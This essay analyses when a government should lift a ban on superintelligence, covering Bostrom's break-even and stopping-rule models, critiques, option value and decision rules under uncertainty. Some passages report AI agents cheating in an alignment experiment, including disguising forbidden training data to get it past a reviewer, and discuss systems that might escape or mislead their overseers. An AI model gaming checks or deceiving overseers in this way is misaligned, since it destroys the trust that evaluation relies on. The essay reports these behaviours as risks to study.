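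The dispute is therefore about whether narrower AI could deliver very long lives. Better screening is far from stopping ageing, and one trial is little evidence on whether narrower AI could do that. Bostrom doubts that AI just short of superintelligence would cut death rates quickly, because new treatments have to go through long clinical trials and then reach billions of people. He accepts, though, that an effective anti-ageing therapy from any source would be a reason to wait much longer. Clinical trials would also delay treatments that a superintelligence discovered, unless it could somehow make the trials unnecessary.

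Nobody knows how long people would live in fifty years' time without superintelligence, but the break-even probability depends on it. If permitted AI, short of superintelligence, eventually gave people 700 years, half of what Bostrom expects from success, the break-even probability would be 50%. Several readers of the paper objected that Bostrom treats medical progress without superintelligence as a variation on the main model and never estimates how likely it is. The criticism is fair because the calculation compares the two futures.

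### Well-being, preferences and consent

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, criticizes Bostrom's paper on three grounds. It counts only people alive today, which surprised Häggström because Bostrom's earlier work helped make the far future a central concern in ethics. It measures how long and how well people would live but largely ignores what they want. It also does not address consent, although Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

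The strongest of these objections to the 97% figure is about preferences. Many people want their children to outlive them and want humanity to continue, and some have no wish to live for a thousand years. Häggström suspects that an average person would not accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for such a lifespan. He may be right, but nobody can be sure without asking people, and they might answer differently if they were seriously ill. One reader of his essay replied that they would accept 1% and would seriously consider 20%.

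Bostrom considers people's concern for others and argues that it roughly cancels out. Grandparents may want superintelligence later for their grandchildren's sake, while young people may want it sooner for their grandparents' sake. But this argument covers only concern for people already alive, so it leaves out the wish for humanity to continue.

Bostrom answered similar criticisms in the online discussion of the paper. He said he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but was exploring its implications because it may be part of a more plausible view. His earlier papers had explored the implications of the impersonal view. He also argued that governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to serving all possible future people, since they spend far less on preventing climate change or managing nuclear waste than on the present population. Critics pointed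 out that governments plan for nuclear waste over centuries, and that caring less about future people is different from not caring whether any will exist.

Häggström expected a defence like this and calls the paper's disclaimer a "deniability clause". He objects that a writer who publishes only the half of the analysis that favours speed is responsible for how policymakers use it. Bostrom had planned to include the impersonal half but dropped it to avoid making the paper even longer. The omission doesn't make the published calculations wrong, but anyone who quotes the 97% without its assumption about future people gives an incomplete answer.

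Another reader tested the model with a different bargain, in which p is the share of people who die. In the model, a 97% chance that everyone dies counts the same as the certain death of 97% of people, with 1,400 years of life for the rest. Most people would find the second bargain monstrous, yet on any view that gives weight to the future it is better, because the survivors could have descendants. Bostrom replied that killing people by lottery may be morally different from allowing a technology to develop, even if the numbers match, and that the lottery would leave people with very unequal lives. These differences are real, but they don't explain why a person who would refuse the lottery should be comfortable with the gamble.

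### Tiny probabilities and vast stakes

If the future is large enough, multiplying its value by even a tiny probability gives an enormous number. Häggström recalls Bostrom's 2013 claim that cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. With 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, that reduction (one in 100 million) would save 100 million lives in expectation. In a 2016 book, Häggström wrote that he was extremely uneasy that politicians might take this reasoning literally as a guide to policy, and he now feels the same about Bostrom's paper on timing.

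Supporters of the arithmetic point out that people already act on small probabilities. Wearing a seat belt on one trip has perhaps a one-in-several-million chance of saving the driver's life. If a small chance of saving one life is worth a small effort, then a small chance of saving vastly more lives should be worth a vastly larger effort, and it is hard to say where this reasoning fails.

Critics reply that seat belts work because drivers make billions of trips, so the small chances add up to real lives saved. Humanity has one future, and a change of one in 100 million will almost certainly make no difference to it. Nobody can measure such a small change, or be confident that a given policy lowers the risk rather than raising it. Bostrom himself described the problem in a 2009 story, "Pascal's Mugging". An unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return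 with an immense reward. Pascal thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying, but the mugger can always promise a reward large enough to outweigh the doubt.

Someone who imagines an immense future can also argue against accepting any risk of losing it, while someone who imagines immense benefits can argue for accepting any risk, however large. In Growiec and Prettner's calculations, with a risk aversion of 0.7, 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, success has infinite value, so the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction. With a discount rate of 0.2%, the value is infinite with or without the new technology, so the planner cannot compare the two.

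One remedy for Pascal's mugging is to put a ceiling on value, as risk aversion above 1 does for consumption. But the level of the ceiling is a choice, and Growiec and Prettner's results show that the answer depends heavily on how far below it today's world is. Another is to ignore probabilities below some cutoff, but developers could get under it by splitting up their projects, as they could with a risk budget.

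At a 10% risk, the case for keeping a ban doesn't depend on tiny probabilities. The disagreement would matter if researchers reduced the risk to, say, 1 in 50,000. On Bostrom's figures, lifting the ban would then be a very good bet for people alive today. It would be a bad bet if we counted future generations and assumed a billion people alive at a time for a billion years, because the expected loss of future life would be almost twice the gain. A government that followed the second calculation would be asking 8 billion people to give up about 1,360 years of life each, or at least to wait, to avoid a 1-in-50,000 chance of losing a future of unknown size.

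## What waiting buys and what it costs

The break-even calculations compare lifting the ban now with keeping it for good, but a government can usually keep the ban for another year, let safety research continue and then decide again. Because it is choosing when to lift the ban, the right risk limit depends on how fast the transition risk is falling and on what people lose while they wait.

### When to stop waiting

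Suppose dangers other than AI, such as nuclear war, have a chance m of causing extinction each year, and that a successful superintelligence would end these dangers. Lifting the ban today carries a transition risk of p, and safety research lowers p by a fraction r each year.

If the government waits another year, the transition risk falls by r × p. In exchange, people run the background risk for another year. That costs them something only if they would otherwise have survived the transition, so the cost is m × (1 − p). The gain and the cost are equal when

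r × p = m × (1 − p), which is the same as p = m/(m + r)

Waiting improves humanity's odds of survival until the transition risk falls to m/(m + r), where m is the annual background risk and r is the annual rate at which the transition risk falls. The government should then lift the ban. If the background risk is 0.1% a year and the transition risk falls by 10% a year, the threshold is about 1%. A transition risk that starts at 10% takes about 22 years to fall that far. Humanity's chance of surviving both the wait and the transition is then about 97%, compared with 90% if the government lifts the ban immediately.

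The approach comes from a model Binder published in 2021. As Bostrom summarises it, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background risk. In the example, the chance of a safe transition has reached 99% and is rising by about 0.1 percentage points a year, which matches the background risk of 0.1%. Binder's condition works for any pattern of safety progress, and it gives m/(m + r) when the risk falls by the same fraction every year.

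Binder also noticed that safety research could lead a government to launch earlier than is best for humanity. A government that fears destruction in a nuclear war may face a higher yearly risk than humanity as a whole does. If its own risk is 1% a year, it would launch once the transition risk fell to 9%, although humanity would do better to wait for 1%. Research that cut the transition risk from 15% to 8% could therefore trigger a launch.

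The size of the future does not appear in the formula, because a nuclear war that kills everyone and a failed transition destroy the same thing. But people who disagree about future generations will still disagree about m. For someone who cares only about humanity's survival, m is the yearly chance of extinction. For someone who counts only people now alive, m is the ordinary death rate, because everyone who dies before the launch loses the long life that superintelligence might have given them. Bostrom sets this rate at 1 in 40 a year, and with r at 10% the limit rises to 20%. His own formula also credits people for the year they live while waiting, which lowers the limit to 18.6%. On his figures, a starting risk of 20% justifies a delay of about eight months, and a starting risk of 50% justifies about nine years.

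An annual death rate of 1 in 40 is too high for judging short delays. Among 8 billion people it would mean 200 million deaths a year, whereas about 62 million people actually die each year, or 170,000 a day. Bostrom chose the rate to match an average of 40 remaining years of life, but a constant rate spreads deaths evenly, while most real deaths come towards the end of those years. Waiting one more year means losing the people who die in that year, about 0.78% of the population. Using that figure lowers the limit on acceptable risk from 20% to about 7%, and a government facing a 20% risk would wait most of a decade rather than eight months.

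The table applies the formula to several values of m. The lowest comes from *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), which cites an estimate that humanity's annual risk of extinction from natural causes is below 1 in 870,000.

| What people lose by waiting | Yearly rate (m) | Limit if risk falls 1% a year | Limit at 10% a year | Limit at 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
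| Extinction from natural causes only | 1 in 870,000 | 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.0004% |
| Extinction from all causes except AI, as in the example | 0.1% | 9% | 1% | 0.3% |
| Deaths at the world's present rate | 0.78% | 44% | 7% | 2.5% |
| Deaths at Bostrom's rate | 2.5% | 71% | 20% | 8% |

The formula treats p and r as known and r as constant, though nobody has measured either. It assumes that success removes the whole background risk, that the ban holds until the government chooses to lift it, and that extinction is the only bad outcome. It also ignores how good life would be after success. This matters less than one might expect if the risk is still falling by 10% a year, because waiting then keeps most of the benefit available and improves the odds of getting it. At that rate of decline, with Bostrom's death rate and a 3% discount on future years, launching at a risk above about 34% is worse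 than waiting even if life after success would be infinitely good. The one-time comparison had no such limit, so letting the government choose a date removes some of the most extreme conclusions.

Slower safety progress raises the limit on acceptable risk, which seems backwards. If progress stops completely and the background risk stays constant, the formula gives a limit of 100%. A government should then accept any risk short of certain extinction, because the background risk will eventually kill everyone. But the background risk may fall for other reasons, and then the conclusion fails. A government whose safety research has stalled should probably look for better research, or for other ways to reduce the background risk, before taking such a gamble.

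### Studying the system before releasing it

Safety research may not progress at a steady rate. In the fuller version of Bostrom's model, researchers make moderate progress before the dangerous system exists, since they can study only its weaker predecessors. Progress speeds up sharply once they can examine the real system, run it under restrictions and use it to help with the research. Progress later slows because they solve the easier problems first.

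The next table shows one of his scenarios, in which the system already exists. The last two columns apply m/(m + r) to each stage, after converting the yearly fall to a continuous rate.

| Stage after the system exists | Length | Fall in risk a year | Limit at a 2.5% death rate | Limit at a 0.1% extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very rapid progress | 0.3 years | 70% | 2% | 0.08% |
| Fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 8% | 0.35% |
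| Medium progress | 5 years | 5% | 33% | 1.9% |
| Very slow progress | No end | 2% | 55% | 4.7% |

The limit jumps whenever progress slows down, so the best time to launch is often the end of a stage. Suppose the system starts with a 20% risk. After the first stage the risk is 14%, still above the new limit of 8%. After the second it is about 10.5%, far below the new limit of 33%, so the wait should end after 1.3 years. Bostrom's full model gives the same pause, although it also includes discounting, a better life after success and aversion to risk. In the same scenario, the best pause in his model is zero at a starting risk of 1%, 3.6 months at 5%, 1.3 years at 50% and 6.3 years at 80%.

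These short pauses leave a lot of risk. The system that starts at 20% launches at more than 10%, and the one that starts at 80% launches at about 32%. The pauses are short mainly because of the death rate. A government that counted only extinction, at 0.1% a year, would have to wait about 33 years to launch the same 20% system, by which time its risk would have fallen to 4.7%.

Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He often finds it best to reach the system sooner and then pause, because a year of research on the finished system achieves more than a year spent on its predecessors. In a scenario where the system would normally arrive in five years with a starting risk of 20%, the best plan is to build it at once, pause for 1.3 years and launch it 3.7 years before it would otherwise have existed. A ban on development instead delays the stages when research progresses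 fastest and adds years of slower research.

This advice assumes that all the danger comes at launch. But a system capable enough to be worth studying may also be capable enough to escape from the people studying it or mislead them about their findings, in which case most of the risk comes from building it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats the danger as building up during development and finds that a fixed period of safety research should usually come early, because knowledge gained early reduces risk for more of the development process. Pausing later is better only if stronger models make the research more productive and the early knowledge would have become outdated. Bostrom's conclusion depends on the first condition, which he assumes.

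A government could get some of the benefits of both waiting and building. It could keep the general ban but let one closely monitored project build systems in small steps, stopping at each to check whether the safety methods still work. Scher and colleagues' treaty discussion allows for something like this at the end. At every step, including the first, the government would have to decide how much risk to accept.

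### Letting tests set the date

Bostrom also considers a decision-maker who, unlike those in the models so far, does not know the risk. The system's starting risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, and researchers run a test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30% risk fails a given test 30% of the time. After each result, the decision-maker updates the odds and chooses whether to launch or keep working, so a run of passes leads to an early launch and repeated failures lead to a long delay.

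Testing improves the result in all eight of Bostrom's scenarios, but in different ways. In the one described above, tests lengthen the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and cut the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, where the third stage is twice as productive, they shorten the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raise the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. Tests are therefore useful even when they do not make the launch safer, because they keep people from waiting longer when the system is already fairly safe.

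The tests in this model are weak. A system with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time and one with a 20% risk passes 80% of the time, so a single pass is little evidence of which one is being tested. Even twenty passes in a row would raise the odds that it is the safer system only about tenfold. For a risk limit of 1% or below, the tests would need to be far better and to work on a system that was trying to pass. Bostrom adds that testing has value only if the people in charge will let the results change their decision. A test is of little use to a company that has announced a launch date or a government that has promised never to lift its ban.

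### What a year of delay costs

If superintelligence would stop most deaths, the expected number of deaths from each year of delay is about 60 million times the chance that the transition would have gone well. A slow rollout of new treatments doesn't reduce this number, because a year's delay still postpones the end of those deaths by a year. Delay harms some people more than others. By the simple formula, if the risk falls by 10% a year, someone with a 10% chance of dying this year should accept a 50% transition risk, while a healthy 20-year-old should accept less than 1%. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off makes the best date earlier, because old, sick and poor people have the least to lose and the least time to wait.

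The world may also become more dangerous during the delay. Less capable AI could help people make biological weapons or destabilise relations between states. If the death rate doubled once superintelligence was within reach, Bostrom's pause for a 20% risk would fall from 1.3 years to less than seven months. Medical progress would lengthen the pause. If a treatment developed without superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, and future years were discounted at only 1.5%, his pause for a 50% risk would grow from 1.3 years to about 15.

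A ban that may fail adds a different cost. Suppose that each year there is a chance e that a secret project or a defecting state builds superintelligence first, with a risk q that is higher than the risk the government would accept. The limit becomes

p = (m + e × q)/(m + r + e)

How well a government can enforce a ban has a large effect on the limit of risk it should accept. If the background risk is 0.1% a year and safety progress is 10% a year, that limit is 1%. Adding a 2% chance each year that the ban fails and someone builds superintelligence with a 50% risk of catastrophe raises the limit to about 9%. Halving the chance of failure lowers it to about 5%.

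A pause could weaken gradually, since a given level of ability takes less computation each year. Bostrom worries that if chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, developers could make a sudden leap when it ends, instead of smaller steps that people might learn from. In the extreme case, superintelligence would run on ordinary consumer hardware and no government could control it. Scher and colleagues propose a ban that also restricts research and chip production. This would reduce the danger but require more policing, and Bostrom thinks a strong enforcement system could be a step toward totalitarian rule.

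Keeping a ban may be in states' own interest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two competing countries, each of which does best to pause once the expected harm from catastrophe outweighs what it could win by racing. When the danger is great enough for both, both prefer to pause. The same reasoning suggests that a ban motivated by fear would lose support as safety research succeeded. Countries might start racing again when the risk had fallen to 5%, long before it reached 1%.

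A ban may also never end, even if everyone meant it to be temporary. Bostrom compares the decision to getting into cold water. A swimmer who means to go in keeps putting it off, and a government that reaches its planned date may do the same each time. Even without weakness of will, each generation of leaders will make the same choice if the people in charge are always young and healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades. Bostrom expects competition to prevent this in most cases. He thinks endless delay is more likely under a single dominant power or an international body with wide discretion, the sort of body the strongest ban proposals would create. A scheduled vote on whether to continue the ban would help, since officials would at least have to defend each extension.

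### The value of keeping the choice open

Waiting has a benefit even if the risk does not fall, because people may learn how large it is. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that an irreversible choice, such as developing a piece of wilderness, should have to meet a higher standard than ordinary cost-benefit analysis sets. A society that preserves the land can still develop it later, and the extra value of keeping that choice open is called *option value*. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of when companies should adopt AI, cites the general result that a firm should require more than a positive expected return before making an investment it cannot undo.

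Suppose a successful superintelligence is worth 100, the world under the ban is worth 70, and extinction is worth nothing. The transition risk is either zero or 40%, and the two are equally likely. Lifting the ban now is worth 80 on average, which is better than keeping it permanently. But if a year of research would reveal the true risk, the government could lift the ban if the risk were zero and keep it if the risk were 40%. That plan is worth 85 on average, before counting any loss from the delay. The government should wait unless the year's delay reduces that value by more than 5.

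Waiting has option value only if the new information could change the decision. If the two possible risks were zero and 20%, lifting the ban would be worth at least 80 in either case, and a year spent finding out which was true would be wasted. So a government that uses option value to justify a delay should say what it expects to learn and which result would lead it to lift the ban. A ban with no funded research programme has little option value, however long it lasts.

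*Pilot Early, Commit Late* also describes a middle course, in which a company spends a limited amount on a trial. The trial teaches the company more than waiting does and commits it to much less than full adoption. A trial of superintelligence would itself have to be safe, which makes the finished system difficult to study. Trials of weaker AI are much safer, but they reveal less about superintelligence.

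Arrow, Fisher and Henry's argument favors waiting less clearly here than in the wilderness case, because deaths during a delay are also irreversible. On a view that counts only people now alive, the value of waiting has to be weighed against the deaths of about 0.8% of the population each year.

### Whether faster growth is safer

Some economists argue that slowing technology down can raise the risk of extinction. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest model, the yearly risk depends on how advanced technology is. People may have to pass through a dangerous stage, in which they can engineer diseases but cannot yet stop them, before reaching a safer one. Speeding up all technology shortens the dangerous stage. If that stage lasts 50 years and carries a 0.1% risk each year, the total risk is about 5%. Growth twice as fast would shorten it to 25 years and cut the total risk to about 2.5%. If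 no safer stage exists, extinction is certain eventually, however fast technology advances.

Their second argument is that, as in Jones's model, people value safety more as they get richer, so a richer society spends more on it. The yearly risk may first rise and then fall as the economy grows. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that total risk is typically lowest at a positive growth rate, which may easily be high.

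The argument is much weaker as a case for lifting a ban on superintelligence, because it applies to accelerating every technology at once, and lifting the ban would speed up one in particular. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that speeding up vaccines and discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may be safer than speeding up everything. They treat transition risk separately and find that faster growth has an ambiguous effect on it. If building a technology is an experiment with a fixed chance of disaster, building it sooner brings any disaster forward without making it less likely. If a few more years of research would make the experiment safer, building it sooner raises the chance of disaster.

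The philosopher David Thorstad has also questioned the safer stage, objecting that people mostly assume it will come. According to a summary of his paper "High Risk, Low Reward", an earlier version of the growth model made the risk depend on consumption. In practice the risk probably comes from technology, so the model gave no strong reason to expect it to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that their current model answers this objection. In that model, advancing technology always raises the risk unless society spends money to reduce it, and a sensible society eventually spends enough. This gives reason for hope if societies act sensibly.

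The growth argument does matter for how a ban should work. A ban that froze the whole economy would leave people in the dangerous stage for longer. A ban on superintelligence alone that let medicine, energy and pandemic defences keep improving would still keep much of the benefit of growth.

### How fast the risk is falling

The results of these models depend on r, which researchers have usually had to guess. Bostrom tries rates from zero to 99% a year. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that safety research has diminishing returns. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) is more explicit about the basis for its figure, a judgment that a 12-month pause would bring the chance of catastrophe down to 40%. Reasonable changes to that judgment move the productivity of safety research between 0.060 and 0.117 a month, and one of the resulting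 estimates of the chance of catastrophe moves from 43% to 58%.

The best direct evidence on the speed of alignment research comes from an Anthropic experiment, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). AI agents tried to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models, including deception, flattery of the user and power seeking. For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to read the literature, propose training methods and test them, with about 30 minutes of training on one chip per attempt. The best methods reduced all ten behaviours, and they also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

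Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 researchers, who averaged two and a half years' experience in AI safety and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. On all seven behaviours the researchers tackled, the agents' best method beat the best human method, after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents cost about $4 an hour and the researchers $150. The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

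In the experiment closest to a real transition, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours working to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model, and brought its alignment score to 65%. The released version scored 72% after Anthropic's full training. If AI agents can do this much in days, safety research whose results can be scored could go much faster than when people did all of it, and r could be far higher than 10% a year.

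But a score on these tests is not a probability of catastrophe. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to research whose success is hard to measure. Some failures are so new or rare that no test for them exists, and others may appear only after an AI has worked on its own for days, which makes each experiment slow. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the improvements survive heavy further training. They expect that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get. If so, r could be high for the failures developers already know about while the total risk grows with each new model.

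Suppose the transition risk is 10%, with 2 percentage points from failures that tests can detect and 8 from failures that they cannot. Researchers halve the detectable part every year. After six years, a government that inferred from the test results that the whole risk was halving each year would estimate it at 0.16%. If the background risk were 0.1% a year, the stopping rule would have the government lift the ban at about that level. The true risk would still be just over 8%.

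The agents' cheating adds to this worry. Chen and colleagues caught it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Usually the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score, but some agents disguised forbidden training data to get it past a reviewer. The researchers reported no methods that came from cheating, but they note that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research could fail even if no agent sabotaged it, which may be a bigger problem than deliberate cheating. Much of alignment research involves vague questions whose answers people judge poorly. Agents could make the same systematic mistakes in all their work, and if people missed them, the finished safety case would look convincing. A government would then measure a high r, estimate a low p and confidently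 lift the ban, though both numbers came from the same undetected mistakes.

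## Choosing when the probabilities cannot be trusted

If the same undetected mistakes could affect every estimate of the risk, a government might prefer a rule that needs no estimates. Economists and philosophers have proposed several such rules for *deep uncertainty*, where no agreed or well-founded probabilities are available. Economists have tried two of them, maximin and minimax regret, on climate policy. According to *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), these rules help policymakers find the strategies that depend least on getting the assumptions right.

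In 1921 the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes separately distinguished ordinary risk from uncertainty, where the odds cannot be calculated. A roulette player knows the odds, but Keynes thought nobody could calculate the odds of a European war or of a given copper price twenty years ahead. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein suggests that AI may involve the same uncertainty. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), he asks whether the chance that AI will do horrific harm within fifty years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and sees no basis for an answer.

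Many economists deny that such cases exist. Milton Friedman argued that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, because their choices reveal one. Sunstein replies that his two Labradors' choices also reveal probabilities about cars and strange noises, but the dogs still face uncertainty.

Superintelligence may be a case of what Sunstein calls *bounded uncertainty*, in which people can defend a range of probabilities but nothing more exact. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, the sceptics' median estimate of existential catastrophe was 0.12% and the worried participants' was 20%. Suppose a government believes the true figure lies between those two but doesn't know where. It can still decide whether to lift the ban if its risk limit is outside that range. A limit of one in a million would rule it out even at 0.12%, and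 a limit of 30% would allow it even at 20%. The government needs another rule only if its limit falls inside the range, as Aaronson's 2% does.

### Maximin and minimax regret

The statistician Abraham Wald developed *maximin* in the 1930s and 1940s. A decision-maker lists the possible states of the world, finds each option's worst outcome across them, and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. *Minimax regret*, which Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, starts with the gap between what an option yields in a given state and the best result available in that state. That gap is the option's regret, and the decision-maker picks the option whose greatest regret is smallest. If w(c, s) is the value of option c in state s, the two rules are:

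- Maximin: choose the c with the highest value of min over s of w(c, s).
- Minimax regret: choose the c with the lowest value of max over s of [best available w in s − w(c, s)].

Savage later became the main authority for the view that Friedman defended.

Suppose a government can lift its ban on superintelligence now, wait and decide later, or make the ban permanent. In this invented example, extinction is worth 0, the world without superintelligence 40 and a successful superintelligence 100. If alignment would have held, waiting lowers the value from 100 to 90 because the benefits arrive late. If alignment would have failed, the government finds this out while it waits and keeps the ban.

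| Option | Alignment holds | Alignment fails | Worst outcome | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift now | 100 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Wait and decide later | 90 | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| Ban for ever | 40 | 40 | 40 | 60 |

Maximin rules out lifting the ban, because lifting it could end in extinction, but it ranks waiting and a permanent ban equally. Waiting is just as good as a permanent ban if alignment fails and much better if it holds, so decision theorists say that waiting *dominates* the permanent ban. Nearly all of them would drop a dominated option before applying any other rule. Minimax regret favors waiting without this extra step, since the most the government could regret by waiting is the 10 points lost to delay.

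People sometimes confuse the two rules, although *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that they give the same choice only in special cases. They can even differ on which choice is cautious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* recounts the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's example of a dying lake. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, be unnecessary or fail, and it would harm animals that drink the water. Hansson values the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to the animals at −5.

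Maximin favors leaving the lake alone, because the worst result, −17, comes from treating it and losing it anyway. Minimax regret favors the treatment, because the regret from a needless treatment is 5, while the regret from failing to treat a lake that the treatment would have saved is 7. Hansson regards leaving the lake alone as the precautionary choice. Chisholm and Clarke, who defend minimax regret, think a precautionary rule should also count the benefits people forgo.

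The choice also depends on which options are considered. If the government in the table considered only lifting the ban now or keeping it permanently, minimax regret would favor lifting it, with a greatest regret of 40, compared with 60 for keeping it. Maximin would favor the permanent ban.

### A disaster during the ban

Now suppose the government considers another possibility. Alignment would have held, but a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic kills everyone during the ban, and a successful superintelligence would have prevented it. In that state, lifting the ban now is worth 100 and the other two options are worth 0.

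Every option now has a worst outcome of 0, so maximin no longer separates them. Minimax regret now favors lifting the ban immediately, because the greatest regret from lifting is still 40, while the greatest regret from waiting is now 100.

Adding a different state favors the permanent ban. Suppose alignment fails but the tests wrongly show that it holds, so a government that waits eventually lifts the ban and everyone dies. In this state, lifting the ban now and waiting are both worth 0, and banning forever is worth 40. The next table shows what each rule recommends for different lists of states. The last column uses the *principle of insufficient reason*, which gives every state on the list the same probability.

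| States on the list | Maximin | Minimax regret | Equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment holds; alignment fails | Wait or ban for ever | Wait | Wait |
| Those two and a disaster during the ban | No answer | Lift now | Lift now |
| Those two and misleading tests | Ban for ever | Lift now or wait | Wait |
| All four | No answer | Lift now | Lift now |

Only the list of states changes, while the values stay the same. Assigning equal probabilities doesn't avoid the problem. With four states listed, the disaster has a probability of a quarter, but if the government split it into war and pandemic, their combined probability would be two-fifths. Sunstein calls the equal-probability principle "essentially arbitrary" for the related reason that ignorance is not evidence that the possibilities are equally likely.

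These rules therefore shift the debate from how likely each outcome is to which outcomes belong on the list. Dominitz and Manski (2025) explain in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* that the decision-maker has to specify the possible states in advance. Their later paper, *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026), adds that decision theory doesn't explain how to do this, and that too short a list makes some options look dominated when they aren't. That happened in the first table, where waiting dominated the permanent ban only because the list left out misleading tests.

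Minimax regret would still favor lifting the ban if extinction were given a much lower value. At −1,000, the greatest regret would be 1,040 from lifting the ban and 1,100 from waiting, a difference of 60 points in favor of lifting. Because both options can end in extinction, the choice depends on the much smaller difference between 100 and 40.

### Narrower forms of precaution

The *precautionary principle* is the best-known rule for acting without reliable probabilities. A conference of scientists, lawyers and campaigners wrote one of its many versions, the Wingspread Statement, in 1998. It calls for precautionary measures when an activity threatens health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that strong versions are paralysing, because regulation and inaction both create risks and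 the principle forbids both. For example, since a disaster could also happen during a ban on superintelligence, a strong version would forbid a government both to lift the ban and to keep it.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner avoids this by limiting when the principle applies. Gardiner (2004) restricts its core use to cases that meet three conditions that John Rawls set for maximin in *A Theory of Justice*:

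- The decision-makers have no probabilities, or good reason to doubt the ones they have.
- They care little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have outcomes they cannot accept.

Gardiner added in a 2006 article that the threats must be realistic. He illustrated the intuition for avoiding the worst outcome with a choice between two options whose odds are unknown. One either pays $100 or gets the chooser shot, and the other either pays $50 or gets the chooser a slap on the wrist. It would be foolish to risk being shot for an extra $50.

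Gardiner argued that climate change meets the conditions, since its damage may be catastrophic and stabilising emissions would cost about 2% of world production. The economist Thomas Schelling had calculated that Americans would hardly notice such a loss, since if their income per person was due to double by 2060, it would double in 2062 instead.

A decision about superintelligence meets the first and third conditions fairly well. The condition about gains is harder to meet, because most people care about curing most diseases, and even more about Bostrom's 1,400 years of life. But a government that waits gives up far less than one that bans superintelligence forever. If waiting delays the benefits by only a few years, the condition roughly holds for a healthy young person, though not for someone who will die during the wait. Gardiner's principle therefore supports a temporary ban much better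 than a permanent one.

In *New technologies, common sense and the paradoxical precautionary principle*, Clarke (2009) agrees that Gardiner's version avoids paralysis, but objects that it applies to far fewer cases than most advocates of precaution want. That objection matters less here, because a government deciding on a single ban only needs a rule that applies to that case.

Sunstein (2006) argues in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* that when regulators cannot tell how large or likely an irreversible harm is, they should pay to keep the ability to prevent it later. This is the reasoning behind option value. For possible catastrophes, he would add special precautions against the worst case.

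In the 2024 essay, Sunstein suggests a rough test for whether regulators should follow maximin, which is to ask how much worse the worst outcome is than the other bad ones and how much they would give up by avoiding it. Suppose one option yields 10 at best and −5 at worst, and another yields 15 at best and −6 at worst. Under maximin, regulators would choose the first, giving up five points of possible gain to avoid one point of possible loss. That is sensible only if the extra point of loss matters a great deal.

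In the table for superintelligence without the disaster, waiting gives up 10 points to avoid a possible loss of 40, so it passes easily. A permanent ban gives up 60 points to avoid the same loss. Its supporters would have to argue that extinction is far worse than a 40-point gap suggests, as people who count future generations believe.

### The ruin argument

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue for a stricter rule on different grounds in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. They confine precaution to threats of severe harm to everyone's health or to the environment worldwide, and would forbid an activity that poses such a threat unless scientists are nearly certain that it is safe. Their concern is *ruin*, a loss from which there is no recovery. They argue that if people keep taking risks that each look small and reasonable, those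 risks will add up to certain and irreversible harm.

Average values can hide a high chance of ruin. Imagine a gambler who stakes everything on each round, with a 60% chance of doubling the money and a 40% chance of losing it all. Each round raises the average result by 20%, so after ten rounds the average is more than six times the starting sum. But the gambler has only about a 0.6% chance of still having any money. The average is high because of a few very rich winners, and humanity has only one future to stake.

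This is a strong argument against accepting a 2% risk with every new model. It is weaker against a transition that happens once, because a risk taken once doesn't accumulate. The argument also counts against a permanent ban if other dangers continue under it. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving a thousand years is about 37%, and the chance of surviving ten thousand is about 1 in 22,000. Avoiding ruin therefore also requires reducing the background risk, whether by building superintelligence or in some other way.

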